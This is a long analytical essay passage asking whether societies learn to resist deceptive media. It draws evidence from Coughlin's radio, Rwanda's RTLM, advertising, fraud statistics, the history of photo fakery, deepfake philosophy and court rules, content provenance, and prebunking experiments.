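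A fall of 2.4 points sounds modest, but most people in a county with a good signal never listened. Economists therefore use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). It is the share of people whom a message converts, out of those who received it and were not already convinced:

persuasion rate = change in the share who act ÷ (change in the share who receive the message × share not already convinced)

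For Coughlin, "acting" means not voting for Roosevelt. The stronger signal raised the share of regular listeners by 12.1 points. Wang estimated that 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt without Coughlin, and these were the voters Coughlin could persuade. The persuasion rate is therefore 2.4 ÷ (12.1 × 0.707), or about 28%. In counties with many Catholics it was about 38%.

The 28% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 46%. Gallup collected the listening data in April 1938 by asking people to recall what they had listened to before the 1936 election, and it recorded their location only by state.

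The 70.7% is also hard to believe, since Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties and Coughlin would have to have taken 12 points from him. About 27.5% of Americans told Gallup that they had listened regularly to Coughlin. If he converted 28% of the potential Roosevelt voters among them, Roosevelt lost five or six points. Assuming a more realistic Roosevelt vote of about 64% without Coughlin would raise the persuasion rate slightly, to 31%, so correcting this particular problem doesn't eliminate the effect.

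The usual formula for persuasion rates may make propaganda look too powerful. Researchers want to know what share of the people who would not have acted without a message act on it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the formula often overstates this share, and compares published rates for voter turnout with its own, more cautious lower bounds. One source of error is that the formula combines figures for two different groups. It takes the change in behaviour from people who listened because they had good reception, but the share not already convinced from the whole population.

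On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin at the very high end of the scale, compared with a rate of about 11% for Fox News and a typical range of 6 to 20% for news media. The drop from Coughlin in 1936 to Fox News in 2000 is weak evidence that audiences had become harder to persuade, because 11% is at the edge of the uncertainty around Coughlin's figure and the two cases differ in almost every way. Hitler's speeches also had very little effect on votes, even though they came before Coughlin's campaign against Roosevelt.

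A persuasion rate also doesn't measure deception. Some of Coughlin's listeners may have had good reasons to turn against Roosevelt, and voting against him was not a factual error like believing in Martians. The later effects were more clearly harmful. Wang found that cities with one standard deviation more exposure in the late 1930s were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. War bond purchases per person in 1944 were also 17% lower in places with more exposure.

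Coughlin was off the air by 1940, but in both 1940 and 1944 Roosevelt's vote was still about 3 points lower for each standard deviation of exposure to his broadcasts. The effect on the Democratic vote shrank sharply only after Roosevelt died in 1945, and traces remained for two decades. If Coughlin's listeners had come to see through him, the effect should have faded while Roosevelt was still running.

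### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, on the air only since July 1993, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes how the case became a textbook example of hate speech causing genocide, and how an international tribunal convicted two radio journalists and a print journalist of inciting it.

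In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tested how much RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide in Rwanda, affected participation in the violence. Rwanda is very hilly, so neighbouring villages could have quite different reception. Yanagizawa-Drott mapped reception with software and compared it with the number of people prosecuted in each village for violence during the genocide. Participation was 12 to 13% higher for each standard deviation increase in RTLM coverage. Coverage by another station, which didn't call for genocide, made no difference.

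Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. The effect was concentrated in the militias. About 6,000 militia members joined because of reception in their own village and another 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages, together more than a quarter of all militia members prosecuted. Among other perpetrators, the share attributable to RTLM was about 7%. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that nearby reception mattered so much because the broadcasts won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

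Danning makes the most detailed objection and summarises it in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE. Danning argues that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans often gathered to listen where the signal was good, and many worked on hillsides, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member would listen on the roof of his shop and then tell others what he had heard. Danning also found that leaving radio reception out of the statistical model hardly changed how well the model predicted violence.

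The first point is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 51,000. It is a weaker reason to think the true figure is zero, because random error in measuring who listened usually makes an effect harder to detect. The second point proves less than Danning claims. Villages differed so much in population, poverty and other ways that a cause that raised participation by 12% could easily barely improve a forecast of which villages had the most participation. Danning is more convincing in denying that RTLM by itself turned ordinary, peaceful people into killers. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, 90% of the participation would have happened without the station.

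Being better at telling truth from lies would have given only partial protection. RTLM spread lies about Tutsis, but it also told Hutus, truthfully, that the new government wanted them to kill and would not punish them. The station had also gained credibility by reporting the news on the morning after the president's assassination, while the government's Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music. Listeners moved their trust to the source that seemed better informed, as Westling expects people to do with photographs.

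### Why remembered panics are a biased sample

People who say that earlier fears about media were overblown rely on remembered cases, which leave out many of the fears that came true. People keep retelling false alarms because they make good stories about human folly. When propaganda does real damage, historians tend to treat it as part of a war, an election or a genocide. The radio station RTLM appears in books about the Rwandan genocide, and few people would think of it as an example of a media panic.

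Suppose people had raised 20 alarms about new media and five proved justified. If people today remember all 15 false alarms but think of four of the five real harms as political history, they will count only one real harm among 16 alarms. They will conclude that such fears come true 6% of the time, when the correct figure is 25%.

This weakens even Barnes's modest inference from past false alarms, which holds only if the run of false alarms really happened and isn't a result of how people remember the past.

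The academic studies are biased in the opposite direction, toward large effects. Researchers picked Coughlin and RTLM because both were already notorious, and journals are more likely to publish large effects. So nobody can infer from these cases how often propaganda succeeds. But whether the harm was small doesn't depend on that rate. If even a tenth of the perpetrators that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM joined because of it, the station drew about 5,000 people into a genocide.

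### Do people learn to resist advertising?

Advertising is a better place to look for learning, because people see it constantly from childhood and usually know what it is for. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives the standard account of how such learning might work. It proposes that people develop "persuasion knowledge", which consists of beliefs about who is trying to influence them, what tactics those persuaders use and how to respond. People acquire this knowledge from their own experience, conversations with family and friends, watching salespeople and news reports about marketing.

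Persuasion knowledge works through what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. A customer trying on a jacket may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment. Once the customer learns that assistants earn a commission, the same compliment looks like a sales tactic and becomes much weaker evidence about the jacket.

The theory gives a plausible reason to expect resistance to grow with exposure. But people learn about particular tactics, so their knowledge may not help against a new one, and they can use it only if they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. It also doesn't necessarily make them better judges. A customer who has learned to distrust a salesperson's compliments may ignore a true one when the jacket does suit them. In signal detection terms, the customer has raised their threshold for believing compliments without getting better at telling which are true. Friestad and Wright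 didn't equate coping with resistance, since people may knowingly go along with a sales pitch that serves their own goals.

If whole populations have learned to resist advertising, it should raise sales less than it used to. Economists measure this with the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. *How Advertising Affects Sales* (Assmus, Farley and Lehmann, 1984) pooled the estimates then available and found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22. *How Well Does Advertising Work?* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) pooled 751 short-term estimates from studies published between 1960 and 2008, and found an average of 0.12 and a decline over time. Its average long-term elasticity was also lower, at 0.24 compared with 0.41 in the 1984 paper.

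This is the best evidence in the record that audiences became harder to influence, but several other things could have caused the decline:

- Sethuraman and colleagues found that advertising does less for established products than for new ones, so the average falls as markets mature.
- Each advertisement competes with more advertisements than it once did, and people can miss a message without resisting it.
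- Companies that advertise more get less from each additional dollar, even if their customers never change.
- Older studies may have overstated the effect, because companies often advertise most when sales are about to rise anyway, as toy makers do before Christmas.

The last explanation is probably important. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) used one consistent method to estimate the effect of television advertising for 288 brands of packaged goods, and included every result, however small. The median elasticity was about 0.01. Consumers can't have become ten times as resistant in the few years since the studies that Sethuraman and colleagues pooled, so the gap more likely arose because earlier researchers used weaker methods and small effects went unpublished. If so, better research may also explain some of the earlier decline.

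To isolate learning, researchers would need to show the same advertisement to people who differ only in how much advertising they have seen before. Comparing averages from different decades can't do this. It also can't show whether shoppers became better at rejecting false claims in particular, because both honest and misleading advertisements affect sales.

### What fraud losses measure

Fraud is a harder test of adaptation, because its victims have an obvious interest in learning and the public has heard warnings about it for generations. Yet American losses are rising quickly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, counted $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for 2024, 25% more than in 2023. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted $16.6 billion for the same year, up 33%. The two totals overlap, and the FBI's also includes crimes against businesses.

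The FTC received about 2.6 million complaints, as it had the year before, and complaints to the FBI fell slightly, from about 880,000 to about 860,000. Among people who reported a fraud to the FTC, the share who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

Total fraud losses depend on how many people fraudsters approach, what share of them fall for it and how much each victim loses, so losses can rise without Americans becoming more gullible. If fraudsters approached three times as many people and the average loss doubled, total losses would triple even if people became half as likely to fall for the fraud. Cheap messaging lets fraudsters approach more people, while cryptocurrency and instant payments help to increase the average loss.

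The share of fraud reports to the FTC that involved a loss rose from 27% to 38% in 2024, but this doesn't prove that people became more gullible. People who recognise a scam and delete it seldom tell the government, so the FTC has no good count of failed attempts. If fewer of them reported in 2024, the share would have risen for that reason alone. Many victims don't report either, out of shame or because they expect no help. Some of the crimes in the FBI's total, such as breaking into a company's network, may not involve deceiving anyone. To measure gullibility, researchers need to know how many people received each message and how many acted on it, which trials of phishing training can record.

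Losses are a poor measure of individual gullibility, but they are relevant to the argument from past media, which holds only if the harm shrinks. If people have become warier but fraudsters have more than made up for it, then society has not adapted, even though people have learned. The figures don't show whether people learned, but they make it hard to claim that learning has kept fraud under control.

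### How long resistance takes

Where the record shows that audiences learned, they learned slowly. Advertising elasticity declined over decades, and learning can explain only part of the decline. People build up persuasion knowledge over their lives, so each generation has to acquire it again, and some children still take advertisements at face value even in societies that have had advertising for a century.

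Propaganda has worked much faster than that. The Nazis needed about five weeks to turn German radio to their advantage. In Rwanda, the genocide ended about a year after the radio station RTLM's first broadcast, and the station's broadcasts stopped when Tutsi-led rebels seized power. Even if Rwandans would eventually have learned to distrust the station, they would have learned too late.

Coughlin's career lasted long enough for people to react, and the reaction that mattered came from institutions. CBS began carrying his programme in 1930 and dropped it a year later when he refused to tone it down. He then built his own network by buying time from individual stations. He had been on the air for most of another decade when the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code in late 1939 that barred controversial subjects from sponsored programmes. After that, almost no station would sell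 him time. In 1942 the government banned his newspaper from the mail, and his church superiors ordered him to give up politics or the priesthood.

The broadcasters' rule worked against Coughlin, but it also kept honest controversy out of sponsored programmes. Institutional control of a medium also protects the public only while the right people are in charge. The German government used radio against the Nazis with some success until Hitler took over the government and its radio.

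## How photographs came to be trusted as evidence

Newspaper photographs are probably the best historical example of a society adapting to a deceptive medium. In the 1890s American newspapers routinely printed doctored photographs. By the 1940s doctoring was much rarer in the press, and news photographers looked down on it. The change lasted and reduced the harm, so it supports the argument that societies will adapt to AI persuasion as they did to earlier media. But the people who changed were mostly photographers and editors, and readers may hardly have noticed.

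### Fakes from the start

Photographers began altering pictures almost as soon as they could take them. An exposure long enough to capture a landscape usually left the sky blank, so they added a sky from another negative, sometimes using the same one in several pictures. In 1857 George Washington Wilson cut out portraits of society figures, arranged them as a crowd and photographed the result. His dealer had to answer questions about when and where they had all met, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future*.

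The most famous American faker was William Mumler of Boston, who in 1862 began making portraits in which a translucent dead relative appeared beside the sitter. Other photographers suspected a double exposure, which combines two negatives in one print, but a few sceptics followed Mumler into the darkroom and couldn't work out how he did it. New York's city marshal charged him with fraud in 1869. The showman P. T. Barnum testified against him and showed the court a fake spirit photograph of himself, to prove how easily anyone could make one. After more than a month the judge let Mumler go because the prosecution hadn't proved trickery.

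Mumler kept taking spirit photographs, including one of Abraham Lincoln's widow with her husband's ghost. The historian Peter Manseau, who wrote a book about the trial, can't say how many customers believed in the ghosts. He thinks many found the pictures comforting without taking them literally.

The case also set off a panic about photography in general. In May 1869, a writer in the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The writer worried about forged pictures of public figures in compromising company and about the confusion of future historians. The philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023) quotes the column in *What the deep history of deepfakes tells us about trust in images* because it sounds so much like recent warnings about deepfakes.

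In France, Eugène Appert used similar tricks for politics. After the army crushed the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of spring 1871, he produced a series of pictures of the Commune's alleged crimes. He photographed the real streets, posed actors as killers and victims, and replaced the actors' heads with those of Communards, some of whom he had photographed in prison. Then he painted in smoke and blood, added exact dates and names, and sold the pictures as prints and postcards.

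It is hard to know whether Appert fooled his customers. In a Cardiff University blog post, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Habgood-Coote suggests that Appert convinced much of the French public. Two months later, in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) called the question unclear. At least one historian was partly fooled in the 1930s, recognising that the scenes were staged but mistaking the montages for unaltered photographs.

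### How "fake" became an insult

Until the 1880s newspapers could not print photographs directly, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Half-tone printing, which reproduces a photograph as a pattern of dots, made the copying unnecessary, but newspapers kept embellishing the pictures. In 1884 the engraver Stephen Horgan wrote that "all photographs are altered to a greater or lesser degree" before they reach a newspaper's readers. In 1898 an editor of a photography magazine said that "everybody 'fakes'." That year film-makers used toy boats to recreate naval battles of the Spanish-American War. As late as 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he admired "legitimate faking".

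Habgood-Coote relies on the historian Andie Tucher to explain what changed. Newspaper reporters had gone through the same dispute slightly earlier. In the 1880s they commonly invented details to give a story colour, and "faking" was a neutral name for this. By the late 1890s they had begun to see themselves as professionals committed to facts and used "fake" as an insult. News photographers followed them, arguing that the camera recorded the world mechanically and that they personally were committed to the truth. They called colleagues who manipulated pictures "fakers".

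The new norm took decades to spread. In the 1920s and 1930s the New York Evening Graphic still printed "composographs", which combined staged scenes, actors and stock photographs of the people in the news. One from 1927 illustrated the marital scandal of "Peaches" and "Daddy" Browning. According to Habgood-Coote, manipulation became less common only after the 1930s. That was about fifty years after newspapers began printing photographs directly and about seventy years after the New York World's warning.

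A norm among photographers can protect readers who know nothing about photography. Habgood-Coote compares a photograph to an instrument such as a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, usually without knowing who they are. Someone who believes a news photograph relies in the same way on the photographer, the editor and the caption writer. If these people punish colleagues who cheat, the reader doesn't have to check the photograph for signs of fakery. In the terms used earlier, institutions built rules and readers could then reasonably trust the source.

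This account convincingly explains why news photographs deserved more trust in 1950 than in 1890, but nothing suggests that readers became better at telling real photographs from fakes or more reluctant to believe photographs in general. Photographers used trade magazines to defend faking, and many readers may never have heard of it. Readers were probably deceived less often because newspapers printed fewer fakes.

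Norms may not be the only reason photographs came to be trusted. Photographers had often retouched pictures to make up for slow film and crude printing, so better equipment would have reduced retouching anyway. Nobody seems to have counted how many published photographs were fake before and after the norm took hold, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the norm from that of better equipment.

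The norm also covered only deliberate manipulation. Until the 1980s manufacturers calibrated colour film for white skin, using reference pictures of pale women. A photographer who followed the norm could still misrepresent people with dark skin, sometimes leaving their faces hidden in shadow.

### Witnesses who vouch for pictures

Courts came to rely on photographs more quickly. American trials have used them frequently since the 1880s, according to *Photographic Evidence*, by the legal scholar Mnookin. Cabinet magazine recounts an early ruling from 1882, in which Chief Justice James Jackson of Georgia's Supreme Court accepted a photograph of a murder victim's slashed throat because the victim was already buried and the nature of the wound mattered to the case.

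Jackson described the photograph as better than any human witness, only thirteen years after Barnum had shown a New York court how to fake a photograph of a ghost. Mnookin's *Photographs furnish evidence* reproduces his reasoning. Jackson could not imagine a more impartial witness than the sun, and he thought the photograph, its "dumb witness," would be more accurate than people's memories.

The procedure for admitting photographs relies much less on the idea that sunlight records a scene faithfully. Someone who knows the scene, whether the photographer or anyone else, has to testify that the picture represents it accurately. This requirement now falls under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which date from 1975.

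Like the norm in journalism, authentication works even if the audience can't detect a fake. Jurors who know nothing about double exposures can hear a named person vouch for the picture under oath, and the other side can question that person. The person may still lie, but risks punishment for perjury. Authentication also doesn't require photographers to share a professional code, as the norm in journalism does.

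### What deepfakes could take away

Philosophers disagree about how much trust in recordings can survive deepfakes. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, identifies two 2020 papers that shaped it, one by Regina Rini and one by Don Fallis.

Rini argues that recordings serve as a "backstop" for testimony, meaning people can use them to check what others say. If a politician denies having made a remark, a recording can settle the matter. The possibility of being recorded also discourages people from lying. Once anyone can fake a video, the politician can dismiss the recording too, and people have less reason to fear exposure. On Rini's view, this changes the kind of knowledge videos provide. Watching a video used to be like seeing the event, but in a world of deepfakes the viewer has to trust whoever made it.

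Fallis's worry concerns how much information a video carries. He uses a definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, by which a signal R carries information about a state of affairs S when R is more likely if S is true than if it is false:

P(R given S) > P(R given not S)

A video is stronger evidence of an event when people would be much less likely to see such a video if the event hadn't happened. Fallis compares videos to the bright bands of the venomous coral snake. Harmless king snakes have similar bands, and if they became more common, the bands would be a less reliable sign of venom. In the same way, fakes reduce what people can learn even from a genuine video.

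Suppose that 1,000 politicians are accused of taking a bribe and 100 of them are guilty. Genuine videos turn up for half of the guilty, or 50 politicians. Forgers make convincing fake videos of 1% of the 900 innocent politicians, or 9. A voter who sees one of these videos should be about 85% confident that it is genuine, since 50 of the 59 are. If forgers make ten times as many fakes, there are 90 fakes and still 50 genuine videos, so the voter should be only about 36% confident.

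Habgood-Coote replies that Rini exaggerates how independent recordings ever were. Viewers have always relied on the people who make, edit and present them, and some of those people have always cheated by cutting footage misleadingly, changing its speed or putting it in the wrong context. Deepfakes are another way to cheat, but they don't make video a new kind of source. Habgood-Coote also suggests that people don't need a single backstop, because they can check different witnesses against one another.

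Courts have long required a person to vouch for a picture, which supports this reply. But Rini is right that a genuine recording, unlike a witness's word, can contradict the person who made it or show something that nobody present noticed.

Habgood-Coote's reply does much less to answer Fallis. Habgood-Coote accepts that deepfakes make video less reliable but calls the change quantitative. The fall from 85% to 36% in the example is also quantitative, and it could decide an election. Habgood-Coote also argues that if widespread faking made recordings useless, people could have learned little from photographs in the past either. That may be true of newspaper photographs in the 1890s. Readers kept looking at them, but nobody has shown that those readers were right to believe what they saw.

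Hyska's *The politics of past and future* describes another explanation from Rini for why photographs stayed fairly honest. Someone who forged a photograph risked exposure by a video of the same scene, and video was very hard to fake. In 2005, a Popular Science article about Photoshop could still reassure readers that "there's no Photoshop for movies". This could help explain why the norm survived Photoshop, but it can't explain how the norm began, because photographers were denouncing fakes long before most events were filmed. It also suggests that the norm may be weaker without video as a check.

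### Can a professional norm bind an anonymous forger?

A norm against faking deters people who have something to lose. A news photographer caught faking can lose their reputation, their job and the respect of their colleagues. Someone who posts a fake video from an anonymous account may risk none of these.

The norm was spreading among news photographers, but it did little to stop outsiders. In 1917 two young cousins in Cottingley, England, began photographing each other with fairies. Warburton notes in *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words* that they made the fairies from cut-outs and pins. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, published the pictures in the Strand magazine in 1920 and defended them in a book a year later. Photographic trickery was familiar enough by 1922 for a headline to ask whether he was "hopelessly crazy", but he wanted the fairies to be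 real and believed in them until he died.

Smithsonian magazine describes several other hoaxes that lasted for decades.

| Picture | Published | Exposed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War air battles, staged with model planes | 1933 | 1984 | 51 |
| The Loch Ness Monster, a toy set adrift | 1934 | 1975 | 41 |
| The ghost of Raynham Hall, a composite of two photographs | 1936 | 1984 | 48 |

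William Heinemann, a respectable publisher, put out a book of fake photographs of air battles. They came from a woman who said her husband had taken them during the war, and she earned $20,000 from the book. So a professional norm could make photographers less willing to fake pictures without making publishers much better at recognising fakes from elsewhere. This is a serious weakness now that anyone can generate a picture and publish it without an editor.

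Habgood-Coote suggests ways to extend the norm. People could turn "deepfake" into a term of abuse, as photographers did with "faker". Websites could ban forums that trade in deepfakes and remove the tools for making them. Habgood-Coote's example of successful online policing is the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose owners pretended to be Black.

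The hashtag is a good example of a community protecting itself, but exposing an account mainly warns other users, because its owner can open another one. Removing tools can make fakes harder to produce, but people can still use copies of the tools they have already downloaded. Norms are more likely to work on people and companies who distribute pictures under their own names. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argues that a video can remain good evidence when a reliable source presents it, even if footage on its own no longer is. News organisations would then have to do most of the extra checking, and might have to use less material from outside.

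Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga are more optimistic, drawing on biology. If harmless snakes with warning colours became too common, predators would ignore the colours and the snakes would lose their protection. Similarly, if forgers flooded the world with deepfakes, nobody would believe them. They also point out that photographs can remain reliable as long as fakes are expensive, some kinds of faking are punished, and enough people benefit from informative pictures.

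AI, however, is making fakes cheap to produce, and anonymity makes forgers hard to punish. The argument about snakes also holds only if every forger needs people to believe the forgery. But someone who wants the public to reject a genuine recording gains when people stop believing videos. By the time fakes are too common to deceive anyone, honest people can no longer use video as evidence either.

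### New rules for AI evidence

American courts are now discussing whether the old authentication rules are enough. Two proposals are before the federal judiciary, and neither is close to becoming law.

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party openly presents as the work of a machine. When AI output amounts to an expert opinion, such as a program's analysis of what caused a crash, the rule would hold it to the reliability standard for human experts. The judiciary's Standing Committee on rules approved the proposal for public comment in June 2025, but in May 2026 the committee that drafts the evidence rules decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

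Critics mostly said the rule was unnecessary. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Proskauer, reports that the Justice Department thought existing rules already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), while a trial lawyers' group found it too broad. In June 2026 the Standing Committee sent the proposal back for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

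Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had discussed the problem at six meetings and had prepared the draft, but not approved it, when it met in May. The rule would work in two steps:

1. A party who says that an item is a deepfake must produce enough evidence to support such a finding.
2. The party who wants to use the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic.

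The first step would stop people from dismissing a genuine recording just by calling it fake. But it could be hard on an innocent person who appears in a convincing forgery, because someone who was home alone that night may have no evidence except a denial.

One reason for delay is that the problem has seemed rare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges (1.6%) had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. That figure doesn't include fakes that nobody challenged.

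One case in Texas shows how that can happen. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential informant who gave the government a fabricated recording convincing enough to produce a federal indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fake.

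Canada is trying to adapt with fewer new rules. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's guidance on applying existing law. The guidance tells judges to watch both for fake evidence and for unfounded claims that genuine evidence is fake. In a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Ontario is also drafting rules on AI evidence for civil cases, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

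### Recording a picture's history

Brinsa expects that when a file alone can't show that it is authentic, whoever holds its history will have the advantage. Provenance standards are meant to build that history into the file. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera that follows the standard computes a short code from the image and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Editing software can add its own signed entries. Anyone can later recompute the code, and if someone has altered the image without recording the change, the codes won't match.

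This could restore some of the independence that Rini values. Hyska distinguishes telling people something, which depends on their trust in the speaker, from showing them evidence that the speaker could not have made up. Someone who draws a bank transfer is only telling people about it, but an entry in a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single person can rewrite, can show that it took place. A signed photograph would similarly be harder for its owner to make up.

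But a signature can show only where a file came from and what people have done to it since. A signing camera would have certified the 1933 pictures of model planes, because they were unaltered photographs. A missing signature also doesn't show that a picture is fake, since most genuine pictures have no signed history, and a picture can lose its history when someone takes a screenshot or a website converts the file. If people distrusted every unsigned picture, they would reject genuine ones from anyone with an old phone. And somebody still has to decide whose keys to trust, as editors once had to decide which photographers to trust.

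### Do worried readers turn to a trusted newspaper?

Readers who can't judge images themselves may come to value publishers who can. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper that employs one of the researchers.

In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to say which were made by AI, while the other half guessed the countries where similar pictures had been taken. The first group got only 28% of the AI questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers, and about 2% got all three right. Habgood-Coote observed in 2023 that most deepfakes were crude, but that is no longer very reassuring.

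The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, and lowered their trust in the media by about 0.05 standard deviations, although the fall was 0.1 in an earlier version of the study by Campante and colleagues (2025). Trust fell by similar amounts for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, public television, the tabloid Bild and social media. Readers thus became a little warier of good and bad sources alike, so their trust was no better matched to how reliable each source was.

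Over the next three days, subscribers in the AI group visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the other group, though this effect faded within a few weeks. After five months, about 3% of the AI group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper loses reliability more slowly than its competitors because it can filter out some of the fakes. Readers can then trust it a little less and still have more reason to use it.

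The result supports the idea that people move towards trusted sources, but only for people who already had one. Readers in the comparison group rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3. The additional visits came from heavy readers, and light readers didn't change their habits. Someone who gets all their news from TikTok might react quite differently. The quiz also didn't change how much readers were willing to pay, and a survey in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. The difference in cancellations is the only sign of a longer-lasting change.

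The experiment also didn't test whether the newspaper is better than its readers at recognising AI images. If it isn't, staying loyal to the newspaper won't protect readers from being deceived.

In September 2025 the same team began a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers, registered in advance as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). One group received an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos. The team has not posted results. The registered outcomes are visits and subscriptions, so the trial could show whether such lessons help a newspaper keep its readers, but not whether they make readers harder to fool.

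## Inoculation against misleading messages

People who learn to resist persuasion only from experience learn slowly, and sometimes only after the harm is done. Psychologists have therefore tried to build resistance in advance. The method they have studied most is inoculation, or prebunking, which shows people a weakened version of a misleading message, along with its refutation, before they encounter the real one.

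### From single claims to techniques

The American psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. He was interested in beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People hold such beliefs confidently but have never had to defend them, so even a mediocre counterargument can shake them. McGuire reasoned that a small, harmless attack would make people prepare a defence, much as a vaccine makes the body produce antibodies.

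An inoculation against misleading messages starts by warning people that someone will attack their beliefs, which gives them a reason to prepare. It then presents a weak form of the attack and refutes it, which gives them counterarguments to use later. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an example from research on climate change. Researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the climate, and gave them facts that refuted the misinformation. This partly protected participants when they later encountered the misinformation at full strength.

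That approach, which *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* calls issue-based inoculation, works only against claims that someone has predicted. Researchers have therefore moved to technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise tricks found in many false stories. Someone who can spot a false dilemma in an argument about crime might also spot one in an argument about vaccines. But a technique is only an indirect sign of falsehood, because an emotional tone, for example, appears in some true stories and is missing from some false ones.

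### A game of *Bad News*

The best-known technique-based inoculation is *Bad News*, an online game that people have played more than a million times. The player takes the role of a fake news creator who wants to attract as many followers as possible without losing credibility, and two meters track followers and credibility (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*).

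The player works through six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, turning groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Each choice the player makes, such as which of several fake stories to share, moves the meters up or down. The player earns a badge for using each technique, wins by collecting all six, and loses if credibility falls to zero. The final score is the number of followers. The game takes about 15 minutes.

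The fake stories are the weakened dose, and the game explains why each technique is misleading. *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 supported by the World Health Organization, teaches players about three techniques in about five minutes.

### The YouTube experiment

Games reach only people who choose to play them. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tried to reach more people with five animated videos, each about 90 seconds long (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Each video warns viewers about one manipulation technique, refutes it and gives a harmless, funny example. The techniques are emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and attacks on a person instead of an argument.

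The researchers first ran six randomised experiments with 6,464 Americans. Participants watched either one of the videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in a version that used the technique or a similar one that did not, so participants saw about five of each.

People who had watched an inoculation video were better at recognising the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved less at judging which posts were trustworthy, by 0.10 to 0.44 standard deviations, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The manipulative posts were not necessarily false. People can learn to notice a false dilemma in a post without learning whether its facts are right.

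The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, and about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw one multiple-choice question about which technique, if any, a headline used. One headline, for example, treated better schools and action on street crime as the only two options. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos.

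Viewers answered correctly about 5% more often. The effect size, Cohen's h, was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. An h of that size corresponds to a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points, or one more correct answer for every 22 viewers. The gain was small, but each view cost only about $0.05.

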